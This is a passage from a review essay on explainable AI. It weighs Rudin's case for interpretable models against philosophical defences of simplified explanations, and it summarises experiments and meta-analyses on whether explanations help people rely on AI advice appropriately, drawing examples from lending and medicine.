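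Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restricts the claim to noisy problems of this kind. She writes that complex neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". In a project to predict manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard weighted sum. Power engineers could discuss the simpler model, so they helped find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions.

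Recent evidence is less one-sided. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and performed almost as well as the black-box models. This suggests that the standard models lagged behind what interpretable models can achieve, although researchers presenting a new model have some incentive to find that older ones perform worse.

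Complex models also hold the top places on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for data in tables, and they are still improving. Two versions of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lead across its 51 datasets. But the benchmark ranks models by Elo ratings, which reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A lender couldn't tell from the ranking whether switching to one of these models would prevent many bad loans.

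Some newer designs narrow the gap by changing what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases and shows the weights. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart. However, a neural network still determines which past cases are similar, so a rejected applicant could see which cases hers was compared with, but not why they were treated as similar.

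For tabular data, an interpretable model is sometimes at least as accurate as a black box, as with FICO's loans, and sometimes less accurate. Rudin's "can't" is too strong as a general rule. Whether a black box's extra accuracy is worth having depends on its size and on the use. A lender that handles 100,000 applications a year would make 1,000 more mistakes with a model one percentage point less accurate, and would have to weigh those against the faults that staff might catch by reading the model. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) predicts that in medical trials across several hospitals by 2029, black boxes will often fail to beat simple clinical scores by an AUC margin of at least 0.05. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The prediction could come true even if black boxes were consistently better by a smaller margin.

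Interpretable models also take more work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification tasks, such as approving or rejecting a loan, no method was consistently best and the characteristics of the data didn't reliably predict which would do best, so an analyst has to try several. Methods that search for the smallest model took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack analysts with the right training, but argues that the extra effort costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. A more worrying obstacle she raises is that a company can charge for each COMPAS score, but could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

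### Tasks with no interpretable alternative

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, objected that restricting machine learning to interpretable models is "often a severe limitation". Large language models are a clear example. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate language and vision. In her theory, noise lets simple models perform as well as complex ones, and photographs have little noise of this kind, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

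In her earlier paper, Rudin argued that designers could build in some interpretability even there. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph, such as a bird's head or throat, with parts of its training images and adds up the similarities to name the species. Such classifiers were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Unlike a heat map produced afterwards, the similarities are part of the calculation, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues interpretability by design for language models, but the leading ones of late 2026 remain black boxes.

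Rudin's conclusion was only about high-stakes decisions. A bank that uses a language model to answer customers' questions can still use a scorecard to decide on their loans. But no scorecard can summarise patients' notes, so a hospital that wants software to do this must choose between a black box with imperfect explanations and one with none, or do without. Gilpin and colleagues' charge still applies to any explanations the hospital gives its staff.

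### When people can read the model and still miss its mistakes

Even where an interpretable model exists, showing it to people may not help them as Rudin expects. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight factors, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

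The two-factor formula was short enough to work out on paper. It priced an apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Because it ignored bedrooms, it was easy to devise an apartment that it would misprice. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,516,000, which the researchers considered far too high.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom saw no model. Those who saw the two-factor formula predicted the model's output most accurately (p < 0.001), so by that test they understood it better. They were also a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-factor black box. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. On the three-bathroom apartment, people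 who saw either the two-factor or the eight-factor formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw a black box (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003).

This effect was small: seeing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the model's price. The effect didn't appear for a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, found the effect again for the three-bathroom apartment, where it accounted for about 3% of the variation. In that experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

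The effect vanished in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. They tested this on another 800 people by telling half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when they weren't warned (p < 0.001), but when they were, they did about as well on the three-bathroom apartment as people who hadn't seen the formula (p = 0.996).

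The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and judges or loan officers might do better with practice. The experiments also aren't evidence for complex models, because the black box was the same simple formula with its workings hidden. They do cast doubt on Rudin's claim that a judge with a transparent model would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime. People could see that the two-factor formula gave bedrooms no weight, and many still didn't correct for it. The experiments also suggest that fuller descriptions may not help. The eight-factor formula described its model completely, yet in the first two experiments people who saw it were worse at predicting the model than people who saw no formula.

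Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still see good reasons for transparency. They could design the misleading apartment only because they had read the formula and noticed how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. They suggest keeping the formula hidden until someone asks for it, and having software flag unusual cases.

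## The view that every good explanation simplifies

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes starts from the premise that any explanation short of the whole model is wrong for some inputs. Philosophers of science can reply that the same is true of most good explanations. A physics textbook explains how a block slides down a slope by assuming there is no friction. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood like this an idealization, and they broadly agree that people can learn from idealizations.

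Their usual example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, with *R* a constant. The law assumes that molecules are elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another, which is true of no real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for the molecules' size and attraction, so comparing the two equations shows how much error ignoring them causes. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% above the van der Waals figure. In a half-litre container, the gap is about 25%. Someone who knows only the simpler law can still understand why a sealed container of gas may burst in a fire, and a chemist knows not to use the law for a tightly compressed gas.

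### Fleisher's reply to the charge of rationalization

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses such examples to defend methods like LIME against what he calls the rationalization objection. A rationalization is a respectable reason that someone offers for a decision actually made on other grounds. Critics such as Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, say that simplified explanations of black boxes give people only "ersatz understanding". He sets out the objection as an argument:

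1. The explanation doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. It sometimes predicts a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, explanations of this kind don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps. He agrees that LIME's weighted sum is nothing like a neural network, and he shares Rudin's view that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. He rejects step 3 because scientific models also work differently from the things they represent and match them imperfectly, yet people still gain understanding from them.

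This reply works only if LIME's falsehoods resemble those of physics, because a simple, false account can also be useless. Fleisher points to three features that they share, including simplification and flagging. A LIME model is simple enough for a person to work through with pen and paper. Flagging means giving a quantity an obviously false value to show that it makes no difference. For example, the ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which shows that attraction hardly affects the pressure. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a photograph that didn't affect the label.

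The remaining feature is focus, which means leaving out things that *do* make a difference so that one pattern is easier to see. Fleisher's example is a model of vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to neighbours that failed to find a meal. The model shows that bats that return favours do better in the long run, which explains how this habit could evolve. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect evolution, but including them would obscure the benefit of sharing. LIME achieves focus by using only cases similar to the one it explains. Its explanations can therefore leave out a factor that would matter if it changed drastically, on the grounds that people are more likely to make small changes.

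Flagging and focus create a problem when they occur together. A factor missing from a LIME chart may make no difference, or it may make a large one that the method has set aside. Fleisher says that any competent user will recognise a flagged value as false and take the hint. A physicist can do so because she already knows that molecules attract one another. But the imaginary lender rejects people for low income or for living in one district, and an applicant doesn't know that the model uses districts. If her chart doesn't mention the district, she has nothing to recognise as false.

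Fleisher notes that LIME and SHAP often give conflicting explanations of the same decision and that successful uses may be rare at present. He wants people to judge these explanations as they judge scientific models, partly by how well they predict. He concludes only that nothing *in principle* prevents a false explanation from giving understanding. That is enough to defeat step 3, and it weakens Rudin's inference that people can't trust an explanation because it is sometimes wrong. But it doesn't justify any particular letter from a bank. Fleisher himself holds that a bank owes a rejected applicant its real reason, so it may cite her income only if her income drove the decision.

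### How false an explanation can be

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar position by asking what explanations are for. On the traditional philosophical account, an explanation must be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this standard for an opaque model, so researchers should aim for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. He compares a good surrogate to a subway map, which alters the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a model can be "true enough", meaning that people don't go wrong by relying on it for the purpose at hand.

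Two cases that Páez discusses help show when an inaccurate account can still give understanding. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge can understand why it fell, even though the theory is strictly false. Someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring doesn't understand the fire at all. An account of the lender's decisions based only on income can be like either case. It leaves out a condition that doesn't apply to a rejected applicant outside the district, but for one in the district who earns 40,000, it names the wrong cause, as the vandal explanation does.

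Páez is more critical of LIME than Fleisher is. A user who changes an input and watches the output learns which inputs go with which outputs, but Páez thinks real understanding requires some knowledge of how the model works. Without it, he says, people trust the black box as they would an oracle. He prefers surrogates that represent the whole model, provided they are as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations".

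### When people don't need to understand the model

Some questions can be answered without an explanation of how a model works. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* separates questions about how a model works from questions about the thing it models. Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. People don't need to follow every coin to learn from this that mild preferences *could* segregate a city, but they need evidence from real cities to learn whether such preferences did. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

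She then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- **Melanoma:** the network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **Future illness:** the network predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' past decisions to order tests, so it reveals less about why people fall ill.
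- **Sexual orientation:** the network could tell which of two men identified as gay 91% of the time when it had five photographs of each. But it relied partly on grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, so it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

If opacity were the obstacle, people would learn equally little from all three. Jensen (2026) challenges Sullivan's account in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. Even if Sullivan is right, her account offers little help to a rejected applicant, who wants to know why the lender's model rejected her, not why people in general default on loans. Sullivan accepts that opacity can block understanding of how the model works. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she also argues that scientists need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm.

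### Why people want partial explanations

There is also a psychological case for simplifying. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He found that people rarely, if ever, expect a complete list of causes. The person explaining selects a few, in a biased way, and fits them to what they think the listener believes. Explanations are also contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil.

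People who ask for an explanation often don't state the foil, the alternative they expected, although the right answer depends on it. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, imagine someone asking why a classifier labelled a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. The colour is a good answer if the person expected another bird, such as a chickadee, but the wings and beak are a better answer if the person expected denim trousers.

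This gives defenders of simplification a better argument than people's liking for short answers. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) point out in *Explainable AI* that an answer to a contrastive question can be complete without covering every cause, because it only has to explain the difference between two cases. Suppose an applicant in the lender's district earns 40,000 and asks why she was rejected when a colleague on the same salary got a loan. "You live in the district and he doesn't" is a true and complete answer, even though it omits the income threshold. An applicant elsewhere who earns 28,000 and compares herself with a colleague on 35,000 needs to hear only about the threshold. One factor is enough for each applicant if the lender knows whom she is comparing herself with, but a lender sending a standard letter has to guess.

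Counterfactual explanations don't automatically solve this. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that researchers often confuse them with contrastive explanations, which identify what separates two outcomes. The difference is less clear when only two outcomes are possible, such as approval and rejection. The paper proposes basing the foil, the alternative used for comparison, on the person's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning.

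But explanations that people want can still misinform them. Weld and Bansal cite a psychologist, Lombrozo, who found that people preferred an explanation with one cause to an explanation with several, even when the longer one was more probable. Another psychologist, Koehler, found that merely explaining a claim made people think it more likely to be true. Miller's findings therefore support communicating through short, selective explanations, but they don't show that the selected factors are the right ones. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and asked for concrete examples, but an AI expert in the study warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine.

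### Approximation with room for questions

Weld and Bansal accept that simplifying a large neural network always sacrifices some faithfulness, but think people can't understand many systems without simplification. This leads to what they call the "central conundrum" of how a user can trust that the simple explanation doesn't hide something important.

They propose letting people ask follow-up questions. A user could name a different foil, ask for more detail about one group of cases, see the training examples that most influenced the decision, or change the input to see the effect. In their example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a fish, but LIME's explanation makes the user suspect that the classifier is relying on the background. She asks for the most influential training images. These contain sea anemones, but they also suggest that the classifier has learned to recognise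 a clownfish. To check, she removes the background from her photograph and runs the classifier again.

Under this proposal, the first explanation can be short because it no longer has to answer everyone's questions. The lender could begin with the income rule and mention the district to anyone who asks why an applicant above 30,000 was rejected. But the user in the illustration knew what to be suspicious of, while an applicant who finds the income rule clear has no reason to ask about districts.

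Weld and Bansal say that users should be able to keep asking questions until they are satisfied with their understanding. But satisfaction may be a poor sign that they can stop, because in Kaufman and colleagues' loan study, people's ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to their test scores. Weld and Bansal's definition of an intelligible model suggests a better sign. They call a model intelligible to the extent that a person can predict how changing a factor would change the output and can reliably adjust the model's response. A system could ask users to make a few such predictions and offer more detail to those who get them wrong.

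### What makes an idealization legitimate

These arguments do not justify every falsehood. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model's users wanted to know where the pollution came from, and this shortcut overstated the farms' share. The ideal gas law distorts only factors that barely affect the answer at low pressure and high temperature. A legitimate idealization therefore has to keep the factors that matter for the question being asked.

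Sullivan suggests ways to turn this into a test. The strictest requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input, and the lender's income rule fails because it matches in only 95% of cases. Another looks at one decision at a time. Let *b* be the black box, *X* the applicant's details and *I* the set of details that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

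*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every subset *Y* of *I*,

meaning that removing any of the supposedly irrelevant details leaves the decision unchanged. This resembles the faithfulness test that keeps only the factors named in an explanation, although Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured her version.

Suppose the lender explains every rejection by income alone, and consider what happens if the district drops out of the calculation:

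| Rejected applicant | Decision without the district condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the district, earns 28,000 | Still rejected | Passes |
| In the district, earns 40,000 | Approved | Fails |
| In the district, earns 28,000 | Still rejected | Passes |

The applicant in the bottom row had an income low enough to get her rejected, so the explanation correctly answers "why was I refused?" But it fails as advice about what to change, because the lender would reject her whatever she earned. Sullivan makes the same distinction between explaining a decision and telling someone how to reverse it. If the main reason was an applicant's race or gender, useful advice would have to leave it out because she can't change it. Sullivan thinks this omission is acceptable if the lender makes clear that it is offering advice and not the reason for its decision.

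She finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations often fail to meet these standards. Her evidence includes a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and attacks in which researchers got LIME and SHAP to hide the most important factor. The attacks show that these methods can fail badly, but not how often they do when nobody is trying to fool them. As a remedy, she considers showing several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds, but she doubts this would work outside engineering because several explanations can confuse people.

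### What scientists know that applicants don't

An explanation that keeps the right factors can still mislead a reader who applies it where it no longer holds. Sullivan writes that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users generally know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) centre their criticism on this problem in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They think most explanations of black boxes resemble scientific models, so they are useful to experts but potentially misleading to everyone else.

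Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Newtonian physics. It works well for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and GPS satellites would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know these limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that to trust a simplified model, a person must know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Scientists learn this along with the model. A chemistry student, for example, is taught when the ideal gas law applies, and gets exercises wrong if she ignores those conditions. An applicant who receives a list of factors usually isn't told when the list is reliable and gets no practice that would reveal mistakes in using it.

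Even simple weights have limits that are easy to miss. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings won't change her mind, since it has probably lost one, but two wings may convince her that it is a fly. She would conclude that it is a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe how her belief changes, because the effect depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs. A reader who relies on such a weight will predict some of these cases wrongly.

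The comparison with physics also overstates how well the limits of AI explanations are understood. Physicists know where the ideal gas law fails, but Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2018 that explainable AI researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or fully describing where they hold. If the lender's analysts don't know where a surrogate fails, they can't tell the applicant.

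Fleisher and Páez both reject the conclusion that Mittelstadt and colleagues draw from the comparison. Fleisher thinks they underrate how much understanding idealized models can give, and Páez sees the resemblance to science as a strength. Fleisher and Páez are right that an explanation can inform people even though it is only a model. But their examples from science mostly involve trained users. Páez says that nobody expects a doctor or parole officer to acquire a computer scientist's expertise. Applicants will usually have even less expertise than these professionals.

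Training may not always be necessary. Millions of passengers use a subway map without studying cartography. They mostly use it to get from one station to another, and they soon find out if they have misread it. But an applicant may use one letter to answer several different questions, and may not discover a mistake until her next application fails. An expert could instead account for the explanation's limits on her behalf. *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a later chapter by Mittelstadt, describes approximate models as tools from which people can derive explanations. A bank analyst who knew where the surrogate was accurate could use it to work out one true statement about the applicant's case, then check that statement against the real model. The applicant would still need to know how far the statement applied.

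Defenders and critics of simplification disagree less than they first appear to. Gilpin and colleagues object on ethical grounds to simplified explanations whose limits people can't understand, an objection that wouldn't apply to the ideal gas law in a chemistry class. Páez approvingly cites their warning about misleadingly simple explanations. Both sides accept that people should know where an explanation stops holding. They disagree about whether people given explanations of AI systems can learn this, which is a factual question that examples from physics can't settle.

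## The view that explanations should be judged by the decisions people make

On a third view of simplification, a good explanation leads people to follow an AI's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers can check whether an explanation does this by watching what people do with it, without settling the dispute over scientific models. Even if a loan officer feels that she understands the lender's model, and the explanation she read matches the model in 95% of cases, she may still miss the model's mistakes.

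### When agreeing with the AI is enough

One way to test an explanation is to give people the same advice with and without it and count their correct decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, even an uninformative explanation.

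Bansal and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. Someone who always agrees with the AI can't meet this standard, because her score is the same as the AI's.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. People judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this highlighted the words that LIME had scored as most influential, and for law questions it was a short argument that one of the researchers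 had prepared. After each answer, people learned whether they were right.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% working alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also higher than the AI's own score. When highlights were added to explain the recommendation, they scored 88%. On the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, and explanations did not significantly improve their scores.

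This average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the explanation made them more likely to agree with the AI in both cases. On book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people easily spotted the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering law questions.

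When a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand, 53% of the people judging beer reviews called the explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic version, but their decisions were not significantly better.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer could make them think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with estimates of the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. It misidentified the ingredient to replace a quarter of the time.

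Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first. The results for the first half of the decision, which ingredient to remove, were:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
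| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall score did not improve either. The averages imply that they also rejected more good advice, since they were correct on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, against 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. For the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, the fall in overreliance was not significant.

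Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might accept some wasted effort on good advice to catch a dangerous error, while a shop recommending recipes probably wouldn't. The extra thinking also helped some people more than others. Among participants who said they enjoyed mental effort, the share of fully correct decisions on meals the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. As in Buçinca's earlier meal study, higher trust went with worse decisions when the AI was wrong.

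### Making the check cheaper than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, took the opposite approach and reduced the effort of checking. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of a correct answer. To check a highlighted beer review properly, a person has to read the review, which is the whole task. When checking saves so little work, many people will skip checking or ignore the AI. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

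The researchers used mazes, which let them vary both. A simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a line showing its route through the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI named the wrong exit.

In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no clear difference in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes, but in 50 by 50 mazes it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers then gave the same kind of route in words ("left, up, right, up...") to other people, who accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. The line and the words described a route equally well, so the difference is good evidence that effort matters. In a small follow-up, the part of the line beyond the wall turned blue, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a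 wrong exit.

Higher rewards also reduced overreliance. When 114 people worked on hard mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, they accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. Overreliance therefore depends at least partly on how much effort people choose to make, and employers can influence that choice by giving staff enough time and a reason to check.

Mazes are a favourable case, though, because the researchers had designed every faulty explanation to cross a wall, which made the AI's mistakes visible. Someone reading a list of factors behind a loan decision has no such clear sign of a mistake to look for.

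### Fok and Weld on verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this difference into a general theory. Weld had earlier proposed letting people question an explanation until they were satisfied, but he and Fok now argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard mathematical problem, which may take a long time to find but is quick to check.

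The same explanation format can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't establish whether the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the next paragraph. A line through a maze proves that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit to check which is nearest.

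Feature importance seldom allows this kind of check, because it shows what the model weighed but not whether the answer is right. A loan officer who learns that low income counted most against an applicant still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Explanations occasionally expose an obvious fault, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because models often make bad decisions for credible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and then the person either rejects a correct answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

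To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. One of their five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also on Bansal and colleagues' list of studies that did not show the person and AI together doing better than either alone. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because they directly varied how much effort checking took.

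Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of good reliance, which this view starts from. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI predicts that both applicants will repay, and one defaults. By that definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she relied on the AI when, given what she knew, it was more likely to be right than she was.

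Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it's right. With the AI's help, one of them improves from 80% accuracy to 82%, and the other from 50% to 55%. Fok and Weld therefore argue that researchers should judge a person and an AI by how well they perform together, and that this is a better goal than appropriate reliance.

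### What the combined studies show

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so combined results are more informative. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either correct or incorrect. The effects are in standard deviations, so studies that use different scales can be compared.

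Most of the benefit of AI advice with explanations seems to come from the advice. People who received both did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone, but only 0.09 better than people who received AI advice without explanations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that 0.09 would be less than one extra correct answer in a hundred.

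Even this small figure may be too high. In the studies that Haag rated least open to bias, explanations added 0.05, which was not significant, while in those most open to bias they added 0.28. The type of explanation (feature importance, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference. But Haag measured overall accuracy, so an average near zero could mean that explanations had no effect or, as with the beer reviews, that they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

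Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, are more optimistic. They reanalysed 74 studies and compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but were never told the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that people use feedback to learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer.

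That is plausible but unproven, since none of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still added nothing. Feedback is also hard to provide in many settings where explanations matter most. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she will never learn whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid.

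### The medical version

Some medical researchers conclude that hospitals should focus on testing models instead of explaining them. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 for "rigorous internal and external validation", which means testing a model on new patients both from the hospitals that supplied its data and from elsewhere. They consider this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. In the same year, Babic and colleagues urged regulators to put more weight on clinical trials and less on whether a system can be explained.

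The case for this view is strongest when a doctor is deciding whether to rely on a model. A heat map may show her which parts of a scan influenced the prediction, but the model's record on thousands of similar patients shows her how often it is right. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) also warn, in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable. But even a good record describes the average patient, so it can't show the doctor that her patient is an exception, which explanations were supposed to do.

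Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images in the model's training data, so clinicians could see which earlier fetus the model had matched to this one.

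| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate helped clinicians a great deal (p = 0.008). The further improvement with explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.6), and practice may also have contributed, since the explanations came last. Clinicians became slightly but significantly more confident in their own estimates, while their trust in the model didn't rise. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better to follow it more closely.

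Some clinicians improved with explanations and others got worse. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who improved, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). This is weak evidence against dismissing people's impressions altogether, since there were only ten participants, and Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of prescribing that found no such link.

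This was a laboratory exercise with no patients at stake, and evidence from working clinics is scarce. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a meta-analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support, none of which evaluated the fidelity of explanations, clinicians' trust or ease of use in real settings. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, recommends telling clinicians what a system is for, where its limits lie, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it. That would give them the validation results in a usable form. But validating a model without clinicians doesn't show what they will do with it. Only a trial in which they use it can, which is a reason to prefer Babic and colleagues' version of the proposal.

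### What people are owed besides good decisions

These experiments all concern people who have a decision to make. A rejected loan applicant instead wants to know why the lender turned her down and whether she can challenge the decision. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), written for CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, finds several purposes for explanations in EU law, including contesting a decision and reducing a company's information advantage over the people it deals with. The audiences for these explanations include regulators, judges and auditors as well as the staff who use a system.

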